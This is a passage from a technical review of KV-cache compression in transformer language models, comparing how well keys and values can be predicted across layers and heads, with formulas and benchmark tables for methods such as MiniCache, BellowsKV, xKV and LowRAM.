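| All keys of a layer, Llama-3.2-3B (1,024 of 3,072) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| One head, Llama-3.1-8B (128 of 4,096) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
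| Five heads, Llama-3.1-8B (640 of 4,096) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

If a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the hidden state, almost any head can predict almost any other well, because every head's output partly depends on that direction. Two heads could therefore have an $R^2$ of 0.7 even if they have learned nothing in common.

### How uneven hidden states are

Published measurements differ enormously, partly because they define unevenness differently. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses the participation ratio,

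$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if $n$ directions have the same variance and the others have none. In 12-layer models with 768 coordinates, it fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports an even more extreme figure for GPT-2, an older model of the same size. After the first few layers, two of its 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance.

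A few unusual tokens may account for much of this. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the hidden state of a text's first token often grows a thousandfold or more in the middle layers and can dominate the statistics of the whole text. The paper measured how widely the hidden states spread across directions, using an entropy that is zero when they all lie along one direction. In Llama-3-8B, this entropy normally dropped to 0.02, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 when the researchers removed what the first feed-forward network added to the first token.

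Attention computes keys and values from the hidden state after normalisation. Even if the first token's hidden state is huge, after normalisation it counts for about as much as any other token's, which is very little in a long text. $R^2$ depends on the covariance of the normalised states, and figures for the raw residual stream can greatly overstate how uneven that covariance is.

Even after normalisation, hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal directions held 40% to 90% of the variation in the hidden states of six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, after every vector was scaled to length 1. These states typically have around 5,000 coordinates. The analysis pooled all layers, however, so some of this variation is between layers and would not help a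 probe at any one layer. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, looked at the inputs to GPT-2's feed-forward networks, which are also normalised. In an early layer, the largest variance along any direction was about 30 million times the smallest. Because of this imbalance, a linear map trained by gradient descent reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact regression formula gave 0.95 for the same data.

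We can't tell from a hidden state's effective rank how much predictability to expect. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and other models have an effective rank of about 90% of their width. This suggests a nearly even spread, which seems to conflict with the account above. But their measure takes the entropy of the standard deviations along the principal directions, not of the variances, and this gives large directions much less weight. They also left out tokens with extreme norms. By their definition, a state with 4,096 coordinates in which one direction holds 71% of the variance still has an effective rank of 92%, and one in which a tenth of the directions hold half the variance has 91%. These are the two uneven cases in the table above, where a single head reaches an $R^2$ of 0.72 in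 the first and 0.08 in the second.

A suitable baseline for a trained model would combine random weight matrices with the measured covariance of the model's normalised hidden states. Any $R^2$ above that baseline would reflect how the trained matrices relate to each other and to the hidden state. An $R^2$ above the simpler chance level of $r/d$ may reflect only uneven variance in the hidden states.

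The directions with the most variance are often not the ones that matter most for the model's predictions, as with $a$ and $b$ in the example. Salfati projected GPT-2's middle-layer hidden states onto their largest principal directions. Keeping 8 directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved about 99.9%, but perplexity was still 145. A probe could therefore have a very high $R^2$ and miss most of what those predictions depend on.

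### From one layer to the next

So far, source and target have come from the same hidden state. AQUA-KV's key predictor uses the previous layer, so its accuracy also depends on how much the hidden state changes between the two layers. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, large changes over a single layer are unlikely.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts the hidden states after a layer from those before it. Their linearity score subtracts the averages, scales both sets of vectors to the same total size and takes

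$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert^2,$$

which is the $R^2$ of a linear regression on the text used to fit it. The score was close to 0.99 in the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models they tested, though it declined somewhat on average during pretraining. Shutova and colleagues cite this result as a reason for trying linear predictors.

A score of 0.99 is weak evidence about what the layers compute. If a layer's update is completely unpredictable but only a tenth as long as the hidden state it is added to, the update has about 1% of the variance. Copying the old state then gives an $R^2$ of $1/1.01$, or 0.99. With an update 30% as long, copying still gives 0.92. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that updates were small compared with the residual stream. When they tried to predict only the update, the score fell considerably.

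The directions with the most variance raise the score further. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-7B-Chat and other models, a common measure of similarity between neighbouring layers mostly reflects the three largest principal components. Whole hidden states may therefore look very similar even when the many low-variance directions change more.

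Later work has examined the updates separately. Salfati fitted linear maps to each layer's update and reports that $R^2$ was about 0.95 throughout GPT-2, but rose from 0.17 in the first layer of Mistral-7B to 0.93 in the last. Whipp studied only the feed-forward networks and found that scores varied much more across GPT-2, from 0.996 in the third layer to 0.22 in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function but showed a different pattern, so Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and doesn't follow from the architecture.

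The two sets of GPT-2 figures are not directly comparable, because Salfati's updates include attention. Salfati's formula also leaves in the average update, which can raise the score, and the study used held-out text only to measure perplexity. Whipp subtracted averages and scored the maps on held-out text, so Whipp's results are the better guide to how nonlinear an update can be.

Approximate linearity also depends on the layers below. Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral-7B with a linear map, and perplexity rose by 1.71. Replacing five layers one after another raised it by 151, and the $R^2$ of the fits dropped from 0.94 to 0.60, because each replacement changed the inputs to the layers above. A linear relationship on ordinary text is enough to predict the cache, where the model runs unchanged, but it doesn't mean the model can do without those layers.

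Each layer's update is limited in direction as well as size. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a single Llama layer's contributions lie mostly within about 500 to 800 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so much of the hidden state changes little in any one layer. The last layers can be an exception. In Oskin's models, the residual stream grew by a factor of 1.74 over these layers, and 64% of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could produce.

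Normalisation could disturb this continuity because it rescales every token separately, but the effect seems small. Tomar and colleagues found that the normalised inputs to successive layers of Llama-3.1-8B look very similar. Their compression method stores only the differences between these inputs, and on Llama-2-7B it needed 3 bits per number to stay within 0.01 of the original perplexity.

Similar inputs don't make the keys of neighbouring layers similar as numbers, because each layer has its own projection matrix, as *BellowsKV* (2026) points out. Nor do they guarantee that one layer's keys predict the next layer's. Since the earlier keys are a linear function of the earlier hidden state, the explained variance is a product of two factors:

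$$R^2(k_{\ell-1} \to k_\ell) = R^2(h_{\ell-1} \to k_\ell)\; R^2(k_{\ell-1} \to k^*_\ell),$$

where $k^*_\ell$ is the best linear prediction of the new keys from the whole earlier hidden state. Continuity between layers makes the first factor large. The second is the same kind of quantity as before and depends on the weights and the covariance. With an evenly spread hidden state and unrelated weights, it would be about 0.33 for Llama-3.2-3B, and no amount of continuity could raise the product above that. The previous layer's keys actually explain 80% or more of the variance, so uneven variance, related weights or both must contribute.

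Keys are easier than values to predict from the previous layer, and this difference must come from the trained matrices. Uneven variance alone can't explain it, because in Llama-3.2-3B a layer's keys and values have the same number of coordinates and come from the same hidden state. If the weights were random, both would be about equally predictable.

*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found the hidden-state direction to which each weight matrix responds most strongly. For the key matrices, this direction changes smoothly from layer to layer, and three dimensions capture 51% of its variation across the 32 layers, compared with 19% for the value matrices. If keys in neighbouring layers depend on similar features and values depend on more varied ones, keys should be easier to predict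 across layers. However, this comparison covers only the strongest direction of each matrix, whereas a probe can use all 1,024 coordinates.

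## Neighbouring layers: similar inputs, dissimilar keys and values

If one layer's keys predict most of the next layer's, it seems that software could store a single copy for both. Several teams have tried this, but their measurements of the similarity between neighbouring layers' caches appear to contradict each other. *MiniCache* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that neighbouring layers have highly similar keys and values. Two papers from 2026, *BellowsKV* and *VFOLD* (Verma, Kim and colleagues), found almost no numerical resemblance.

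### What the similarity measures capture

Liu and colleagues ran LLaMA-3-70B on three question-answering and arithmetic benchmarks. They found low similarity between the caches of neighbouring shallow layers and high similarity from the middle of the model upwards. Their measure was the angle between a token's vectors in the two layers, as a fraction of a half turn:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{|x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell-1}|}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

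The formula uses the absolute value of the dot product, so perpendicular vectors have the largest possible distance, 0.5, and vectors that point in opposite directions count as identical. If we read the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, unrelated vectors look half similar.

*BellowsKV* reports cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors. Between neighbouring layers, the average similarity for keys was 0.0016 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.002 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the average for values was also close to zero. The hidden states had similarities of 0.87 and 0.82 respectively. Even these hidden states are far from identical, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.87 are about 30 degrees apart and differ by about half their length.

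In Qwen2.5, the constant bias accounts for most of a key's length, so if the measured keys included the bias, the Qwen figure is mainly a comparison of two constants.

Verma and colleagues also found cosine similarities near zero for the keys and values of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. But the same vectors were much more similar under centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks. CKA compares the relations between tokens. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the vectors of the same tokens at two layers, with one row per token and the averages subtracted. The matrix $XX^\top$ lists the dot products between all pairs of tokens at the first layer, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. In its linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, which simplifies to

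$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose a layer has two-dimensional values, and the next layer has the same values rotated by 90 degrees. Every token's new vector is perpendicular to its old one, so the cosine similarity is 0. The dot products between the tokens' vectors haven't changed, so the CKA is 1. A linear probe would also predict the new values perfectly.

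A high CKA is weaker evidence than a high $R^2$, however, because it gives even more weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose two layers share one feature with variance 9, and each also has nine features of its own, each with variance 1. Half of each layer's variance is unshared, so the $R^2$ is 0.5, but the CKA is $81/(81+9) = 0.9$.

The two papers from 2026 agree with each other and with Shutova and colleagues, who found the cache vectors of Llama-3.2-3B predictable but not numerically close. Liu and colleagues got a different result, which may be partly due to the scale they used. The models also differ. None of the later papers measured LLaMA-3-70B, so the caches of its deeper layers may be numerically close, though there is a general reason to expect that they are not.

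### Why the coordinates of values are arbitrary

Multiplying a head's $W_V$ by any invertible matrix $A$, and its block of $W_O$ by $A^{-1}$, changes the stored values but not the model's output. With grouped-query attention, several query heads read the same values, so each of their blocks of $W_O$ must be multiplied by $A^{-1}$.

Each head in each layer can have its own $A$. Training may favour some choices over others, for instance by penalising large weights, but nothing in training pushes two layers towards matching choices. Two layers with similar hidden states can therefore have perpendicular values. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two randomly chosen directions is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, and the signed cosines average close to zero over many independent pairs.

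The residual stream is different because all layers read from it and add to it, so a change of its coordinates would have to apply to every layer at once. Hidden states at neighbouring layers therefore use the same coordinates, and we can compare them directly.

If we change the coordinates of a value $v$ with an invertible matrix $A$, a linear probe's best prediction changes from $\hat v$ to $\hat v A$. A perfect prediction stays perfect, but the $R^2$ of an imperfect prediction can change. Suppose a value has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a probe predicts one exactly and the other not at all. Its $R^2$ is 0.5. If we multiply the predictable coordinate by 3 and divide the matching row of $W_O$ by 3, the $R^2$ rises to 0.9, although the model's output is unchanged. Differences in $R^2$ between layers or models may therefore partly reflect how each scales its values.

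Keys would have the same freedom without rotary encoding, because multiplying $W_K$ by $A$ and $W_Q$ by the inverse of $A^\top$ leaves every dot product between queries and keys unchanged. The rotation $R$ comes between the two, however, so the scores stay the same only if

$$(A^\top)^{-1} R\, A^\top = R$$

for every distance between tokens. As Verma and colleagues note, $A$ then has to commute with the rotation. Since the coordinate pairs turn at different speeds, $A$ can't mix one pair with another. It can only turn each pair by a fixed angle and stretch or shrink it. For a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 for the values.

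Even this much freedom makes cosine similarity unreliable for keys. Rotating every pair of key coordinates by 90 degrees makes each key perpendicular to its original direction, but applying the same rotation to the queries keeps the attention scores the same.

### What happens when layers share a cache

Merging experiments test whether neighbouring layers' caches are similar enough to replace one another. MiniCache merges the directions of two layers' vectors, stores each vector's length separately, and leaves tokens unmerged where the two layers differ most. By default it merges layers only in the upper half of the model. When Liu and colleagues combined this with 4-bit rounding, the LongBench average of Mistral-7B-Instruct fell only from 48.32 to 46.99.

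Merging alone caused much larger losses in later tests. On LongBench texts longer than 4,000 tokens, *BellowsKV* reports that MiniCache retained about 75% of the original score on Llama-3.1-8B, 69% on a Mistral-7B model and 31% on Qwen2.5-7B, while saving only a quarter of the memory. These tests used a reimplementation because Liu and colleagues released no code. The reimplementation follows their text rather than their printed formula, which would do the reverse and leave the most similar tokens unmerged. Differences in code and text length may explain part of the gap, but Verma and colleagues also found large losses with MiniCache. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 92.5 to 41.8 on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks, with texts of 16,000 tokens.

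Verma and colleagues then tested keys and values separately by averaging them across pairs of layers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.7% of GSM8K problems with its full cache, 79.5% with averaged values and 2.7% with averaged keys. Like Hu and colleagues, they attribute the difference to the effect of key errors on the softmax. The result for values is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the experiment left the last 128 tokens unmerged. Much of a typical GSM8K question fits within that window, so the averaging mostly affected the worked examples before the question. On RULER, which requires the model to retrieve details from far back in the text, averaging values lowered the score from 92.5 to 79.6.

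KVSharer, a method from 2024, makes some layers reuse another layer's cache outright. Shutova and colleagues describe its surprising premise, that sharing works better between layers whose caches are far apart in Euclidean distance than between layers whose caches are close. This is less paradoxical if coordinates are arbitrary. The squared distance between two vectors is

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y.$$

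When the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the last term almost vanishes and the distance depends almost entirely on their lengths. The distance is then a poor measure of whether two caches contain the same information. This doesn't explain why distant pairs should work better, but it means their success doesn't imply that layers with different information are interchangeable.

KVSharer also loses accuracy. *BellowsKV* reports that when a quarter of the layers reused another layer's cache, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88% of its score, Mistral-7B 91% and Qwen2.5-7B 50%. On Qwen, KVSharer's search had chosen the bottom layer's cache for the three layers above it. In a separate test in the same paper, two layers shared one set of keys, and perplexity rose about a thousandfold even with the best choice of shared keys.

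### Aligning values before merging them

Because $A$ can be chosen freely, researchers can directly test whether mismatched coordinates cause these losses. Verma and colleagues changed the coordinates of one layer's values to match its neighbour's without changing what the model computes. For each pair of heads in the two layers, they fitted an invertible map from one head's values to the other's using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. They then paired the heads to minimise the total mismatch, reordered them accordingly and built the maps into the value and output matrices. They fitted the maps on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2. Software could then store the average of the two layers' aligned values.

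The table gives the resulting RULER scores. Keys remained unmerged throughout.

| Value cache | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.5 | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| Two layers averaged, not aligned | 79.6 | 91.1 | 78.8 |
| Two layers averaged, aligned | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.6 |
| Four layers averaged, not aligned | 17.3 | 56.9 | 18.1 |
| Four layers averaged, aligned | 83.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 |

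Alignment helps most when four layers share one set of values. Since it doesn't change the function the model computes, the improvement must come from the coordinates in which the software averages the values. Neighbouring layers therefore have information in common that a direct comparison of their numbers misses.

The aligned values are far from identical. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of $c$, their average has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each of them. Verma and colleagues measured about 0.7 without alignment, which is the value for perpendicular vectors. With alignment they measured about 0.85 on new text, which implies a $c$ of only about 0.45 between the aligned values. The benchmark scores show only that the models tolerate a rough approximation, not that the layers store nearly the same content. The maps also connect single heads, whereas the probes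 of Shutova and colleagues could use all eight heads of a layer.

### One latent for several layers

A more flexible approach stores one vector, often called a latent, for a group of layers, and each layer rebuilds its keys and values from it with its own matrix. xKV is a method of this kind. For each new text, it uses the caches of a group of layers to compute a shared basis, a set of directions that represents them all.

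*BellowsKV* uses a fixed latent instead. The researchers ran the model once on 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, half from WikiText-2 and half computer code, and computed the best linear maps into and out of the latent. When layers are grouped in fours, one latent replaces the keys of all four layers and a second replaces their values. The key latent has as many coordinates as a single layer's keys. Storing the latents at 4 bits per number makes the cache 13 to 14 times smaller, after accounting for overheads.

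The next table compares ways of reaching high compression with a shared basis. It gives the percentage of the uncompressed model's score that each one retains on LongBench texts longer than 4,000 tokens. "Rank" is the number of directions in the basis.

| Method | Compression | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xKV, full rank, 16 bits | 4.0× | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| xKV, quarter rank, 16 bits | 16.0× | 83.5 | 79.5 | 54.4 |
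| xKV, near-full rank, 4 bits | 15.1× | 97.6 | 99.2 | 23.4 |
| BellowsKV, 4 bits | 13.1–13.8× | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |

On Llama and Mistral, keeping a quarter of xKV's directions did much more damage than keeping a quarter of the bits. The gap was wider still on a task that required finding an answer in retrieved documents. Two versions of Qwen3 scored about 86 without compression. With xKV, the score fell to 26.5 at 8 times compression on one model and to 15.5 at 4 times on the other. BellowsKV compressed both by 14.6 times and stayed within half a point of the original scores.

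*BellowsKV* does not explain why 4-bit xKV collapses on Qwen2.5, but the constant key bias is a plausible cause. xKV compresses the cached keys, which include the bias, whereas BellowsKV adds the bias back after rebuilding the keys, so its latent doesn't have to represent it. Two other compression methods in the same paper also collapsed on Qwen until the researchers removed the bias.

A fixed basis worked about as well as one recomputed for each text. Llama-3.1-8B retained 98.0% of its score with the fixed basis and 97.3% with the recomputed one. The relation between neighbouring caches is therefore largely a property of the model that is stable across texts.

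### Where the shared information is

*BellowsKV* concludes that the redundancy between neighbouring layers is in the inputs and not in the caches themselves. This is too strong, because its best latent is a linear function of the keys. Let $H$ contain the hidden states of the four layers side by side, one row per token, let $W$ contain their key matrices, and let $G$ be the average of $H^\top H$ per token. The exact keys, before rotation and without any bias, are $K = HW$. The method decomposes

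$$G^{1/2} W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

into directions ordered by strength, keeps the strongest $R$ of them and, apart from a rescaling of coordinates, takes $c = H G^{-1/2} U_R$ as the latent. Since $U_R = G^{1/2} W V_R \Sigma_R^{-1}$, this equals

$$c = H W V_R \Sigma_R^{-1} = K V_R \Sigma_R^{-1}.$$

The latent consists of the principal components of the four layers' keys, so we could compute it from the cache without using the hidden states. The caches contain the shared information, but in coordinates that differ from layer to layer.

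The latent misses only about 10% of the keys' length, or 1% of their squared length, so it captures about 99% of the squared length. A standard result on random matrices implies that if four layers of Llama-3.1-8B had random key matrices and read exactly the same evenly spread hidden state, the best 1,024 numbers would capture about 62% of the variance in their 4,096 key coordinates. The measured 99% is much higher, so uneven variance or related weights must also contribute. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the measured one includes any constant part of the keys, which is easy to reproduce.

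### What "low-rank" redundancy means here

Four neighbouring layers overlap so much that their 4,096 key coordinates need only about 1,024 directions, as many as a single layer has. But removing three quarters of those directions, leaving about 256, loses information that the layers use. This fits with AQUA-KV, which lost more than 40% of its gain when its predictions had to pass through 256 numbers.

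The comparison between dimensions and bits is also less informative about redundancy than it seems. By the Gaussian rate-distortion formula, storing each number in 4 bits can leave an error of $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4% of the variance. Keeping a quarter of the directions at 16 bits takes the same space but loses all the variance in the other three quarters, so it does as well only if those directions hold no more than 0.4% of the total. If they held 2%, most people would call the structure low-rank, but removing them would still be worse than storing everything in 4 bits. Real quantizers fall short of the theoretical limit, so the threshold in practice is somewhat higher.

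Layers that share a latent aren't interchangeable, because each applies its own matrix to the latent, so it obtains different keys and can attend to different tokens. Some architectures go further and train several layers to use one cache from the start, but that changes what the layers learn.

### Rebuilding whole layers

AQUA-KV corrects its predictions with a stored remainder. *RISK-KV* (Wang, 2026) removes some layers' keys and values entirely and uses only the predictions, so that an interrupted conversation can be moved or restored without transferring its whole cache. For each missing pair of layers, a linear regression predicts the normalised hidden states from the keys and values of the retained layers on both sides. The model's own $W_K$ and $W_V$ then turn these states into keys and values. This method can't be used for a new token during normal text generation, because the layers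 above the gap haven't run yet.

In three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, Wang could omit between 18.2% and 33.3% of the cache for past tokens while perplexity changed by less than 0.5%. The effect depended heavily on which layers were rebuilt. In TinyLlama-1.1B, rebuilding layer 2 raised perplexity by about 0.01%, while rebuilding layer 3 raised it by nearly 10%. Wang therefore measured the damage from each pair of layers and then tested combinations, because the effects of separate pairs don't add up. Random noise of the same size as the prediction errors could produce a different ranking of layers, so the damage from an error doesn't depend only on its size.

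The dependence between layers also appears in video models. In the two that Ge and colleagues studied, linear maps fitted on one set of videos remained accurate on others. The researchers also compared the maps with a method that groups similar vectors within a layer and replaces each with its group's average. When the maps and averages took up the same amount of memory, predicting keys from the previous layer's keys gave 51% to 59% less squared error than the grouping method. Predicting values from the previous layer's values and the current layer's keys gave 27% to 41% less.

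## Predicting a head's values from its own keys

If a layer's key matrix $W_K$ is square and invertible, the keys determine the values exactly through the formula $v = k\,W_K^{-1} W_V$. *Slim attention* (Graef and Wasielewski, 2025) uses this to halve the cache by storing only the keys and computing the values when required. For the long-context version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, at one byte per number, this cuts the cache for a maximum-length text from 25 to 12.5 gigabytes.

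### Why the exact case works, and where it stops

Take a hidden state with two coordinates, $(a, b)$, and a layer with two heads whose keys and values have one coordinate each. The first head has the key $k_1 = a + b$ and the value $v_1 = a - b$. The second has the key $k_2 = b$ and the value $v_2 = 3a$. The two keys are two equations in two unknowns, so $b = k_2$ and $a = k_1 - k_2$, which gives

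$$v_1 = k_1 - 2k_2, \qquad v_2 = 3k_1 - 3k_2.$$

If $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the keys are 7 and 2, and the formulas return the correct values, 3 and 15. The same argument works for any invertible key matrix, even a random one. (Some newer designs build a link in on purpose. Gemma 4, the subject of *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), has values that equal its keys in some layers, and *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) presents a model that computes its keys from its values.)

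The exact formula requires the keys of every head in the layer. In the example, $v_1$ depends on the second head's key. The first head's own key of 7 could come from hidden states of $(5, 2)$, $(7, 0)$ or $(2, 5)$, which would give it values of 3, 7 and −3 respectively. In a model with a square key matrix and 32 heads, each head has 1/32 of the key coordinates, so the chance level for predicting its values from its own keys is only about 0.03.

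Limited numerical precision also makes the prediction less accurate. Graef and Wasielewski checked the formula in 64-bit arithmetic on the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, but cached keys usually have 16 bits or fewer. If the key matrix shrinks one direction of the hidden state by a factor of a thousand, the inverse enlarges it by the same factor, along with any rounding error in that direction.

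With grouped-query attention, the key matrix is too narrow to invert. Gemma 2-9B, for example, has 2,048 key coordinates but a hidden state of 3,584, so Graef and Wasielewski propose giving it a wider, square key matrix. The cache would then hold 3,584 numbers per token instead of 4,096 for keys and values together, a reduction by a factor of only 1.14. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change would double the cache, as would storing the hidden states.

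The alternative is to approximate the hidden state with the pseudoinverse, $W_K^+$, which finds the smallest hidden state that would have produced the observed keys. If we keep only the first head of the example, a key of 7 gives the hidden state $(3.5, 3.5)$ and a predicted value of 0. The prediction is 0 for every other key too, so $R^2$ is 0. But as we saw earlier, a regression reaches an $R^2$ of 0.64 for the same key and value if $a$ has variance 9 and $b$ has variance 1.

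The pseudoinverse does worse here because it takes no account of how hidden states vary. It gives

$$W_K^+ W_V = (W_K^\top W_K)^{-1} W_K^\top W_V,$$

which is the earlier formula for the best linear predictor with $\Sigma$ replaced by the identity matrix. It is therefore the best linear map only when the hidden state varies equally in all directions. Otherwise it can do worse than always guessing the average. If the value in the example were $b$ alone, the pseudoinverse would predict half the key, with an error variance of 2.5 against a target variance of 1. Its $R^2$ would be −1.5, while a regression would reach 0.1.

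### One linear map for all texts

In *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how well a fixed linear map predicts values from keys. For each layer of five models, they used 10,000 sequences of web text to fit one map from all the layer's keys to all its values, then tested it on 100 other sequences. The next table compares their average $R^2$ with the chance level, calculated from each model's dimensions.

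| Model | Key coordinates | Hidden state | Chance level | Measured R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,024 | 5,120 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,024 | 2,560 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The two models with the widest keys relative to the hidden state have the two highest scores, so differences between models largely follow from their dimensions. Qwen3-0.6B has a square key matrix and would score 1 if its keys were a plain projection of the hidden state. But Qwen3 models normalise each head's key after the projection, dividing it by a number that differs from token to token, which no fixed linear map can undo.

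The other four models score well above chance, though uneven variance in the hidden states could account for much of the excess.

Lin and colleagues also tried the pseudoinverse, and its $R^2$ was negative on most layers of four of the five models. We would expect this if hidden states vary very unevenly, but there may be a simpler cause. Gemma 3, like every other model in the table except Llama, normalises its keys after the projection, so in these four models the pseudoinverse of $W_K$ doesn't reverse the whole computation that produced the key.

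Delgado and colleagues tested pseudoinverse maps on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of which has this extra step. They computed the maps from the weights alone and replaced all cached values with the maps' predictions. When the map could use the keys of every head in the layer, Llama kept 67.8% of its LongBench score and Mistral kept 39.7%. When each head had only its own keys, they kept 20.3% and 9.7%. Much of the information that a layer's keys contain about a head's values is therefore in the keys of other heads.

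A fixed map can be useful even at an $R^2$ of 0.7. Lin and colleagues added theirs to methods that delete less important tokens from the cache. Within the same memory, they kept the keys of more tokens and dropped the values that the map predicted best. With the cache cut by 90%, their software stored exact values for 5% of the tokens and rebuilt the values of another 10% from their keys. With SnapKV, one of the deletion methods, this raised Llama's LongBench average from 43.38 to 45.20, close to the full cache's 45.69. Fitting the map on a tenth as much text, or on text from a different collection, made no significant difference to the results on Llama.

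### A small network for each head and each text

LowRAM, the method of Delgado and colleagues, predicts each head's values from that head's keys alone. It makes up for the narrower source with a more flexible predictor that it fits anew to every text. After undoing the rotation of the keys, it computes

$$\hat v = \mathrm{ReLU}(k W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 + k W_{\text{lin}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The last term is a linear map that starts from the pseudoinverse solution, and the rest is a small neural network that can bend the prediction where a straight line fits badly.

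While the model reads a text, the software trains the networks for 150 steps on the keys and values of that text. It then ranks the tokens by squared error. For those with the largest errors, it stores the difference between the actual and predicted values, so that the values can be recovered exactly. For all other tokens, it keeps only the keys.

The paper doesn't give the share of tokens that receive a correction, but we can work it out from its memory formulas. In a head with 128 coordinates, the network and linear map have about 49,000 parameters, which is as many numbers as the values of 386 tokens contain. At fourfold compression, this leaves room to correct about 21% of the tokens in a text of 10,000 tokens and about 15% in a text of 4,096. A good score at this setting means the model can work with predicted values for roughly four fifths of the tokens and exact values for the rest.

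Delgado and colleagues chose this source because it performed best in the earlier comparison on Mistral-7B. The alternatives for predicting values were the previous layer's keys, its values, or both, all at threefold compression.

This ranking depends on the setting. Shutova and colleagues let their probes use all heads of a layer, and their value predictor did equally well with previous values or current keys. If LowRAM's predictors also worked head by head across layers, each could use only the head with the same number in the previous layer. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect that head to be the most informative, whereas a head's own keys at least belong to the same attention operation.

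The full method also compresses the keys, using xKV's basis, which is shared across several layers. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its uncompressed score. The RULER texts here are 4,000 tokens long.

| Model | Benchmark | 2× | 3× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RULER | 99.4 | 98.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral-7B | LongBench | 100.7 | 99.4 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RULER | 99.6 | 97.9 | 93.9 |
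| Llama-3.1-8B | LongBench | 98.7 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | RULER | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | LongBench | 97.8 | 95.0 | 94.4 |

Llama's LongBench score is higher at fourfold than at twofold compression, so differences of about a point mean little. Only some of Qwen3.5-4B's layers use ordinary attention, and the compression applies only to those.

Some of the loss comes from compressing the keys. With exact keys, fourfold compression of the values, and 300 training steps, Llama kept 98.2% of its RULER score and 99.3% of its LongBench score.

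### What it means to fit each text separately

LowRAM fits and applies its networks to the same tokens, so unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't have to work on new text. Delgado and colleagues describe the aim as rapid memorisation of the observed key-value pairs. This is sensible for compression, since the software never needs the network for any other text. But it makes LowRAM's results weaker evidence of a fixed link between keys and values than those of Lin and colleagues, whose maps had to work on new sequences.

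The networks can't memorise everything, because a head has about 524,000 value coordinates for a text of 4,096 tokens, more than ten for each network parameter. They can, however, exploit repetition within a text. If a name occurs fifty times, its keys will probably be similar each time, and so will its values, so a network can learn to predict those values from similar keys. What it learns could be accurate for one text and useless for the next.

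An ablation on Mistral-7B fits this explanation. With the values compressed threefold, the full method kept 99.0% of the LongBench score. When Delgado and colleagues replaced the network with a linear map for each head, the method kept only 57.5%, even though they fitted the map to the same text and still stored corrections. A shortage of corrections can't explain the drop, because the linear map takes up less memory than the network.

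Keys and values are both linear projections of the hidden state, so if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, no network could predict one from the other better than the best linear map. A network's gain over a linear map must therefore come from non-Gaussian structure, such as clusters of similar tokens. In AQUA-KV, by contrast, neural networks did no better than linear maps. Its predictors took whole layers as input, which gave them more linear information, and they had to work on new text, so they could rely less on the peculiarities of one document.

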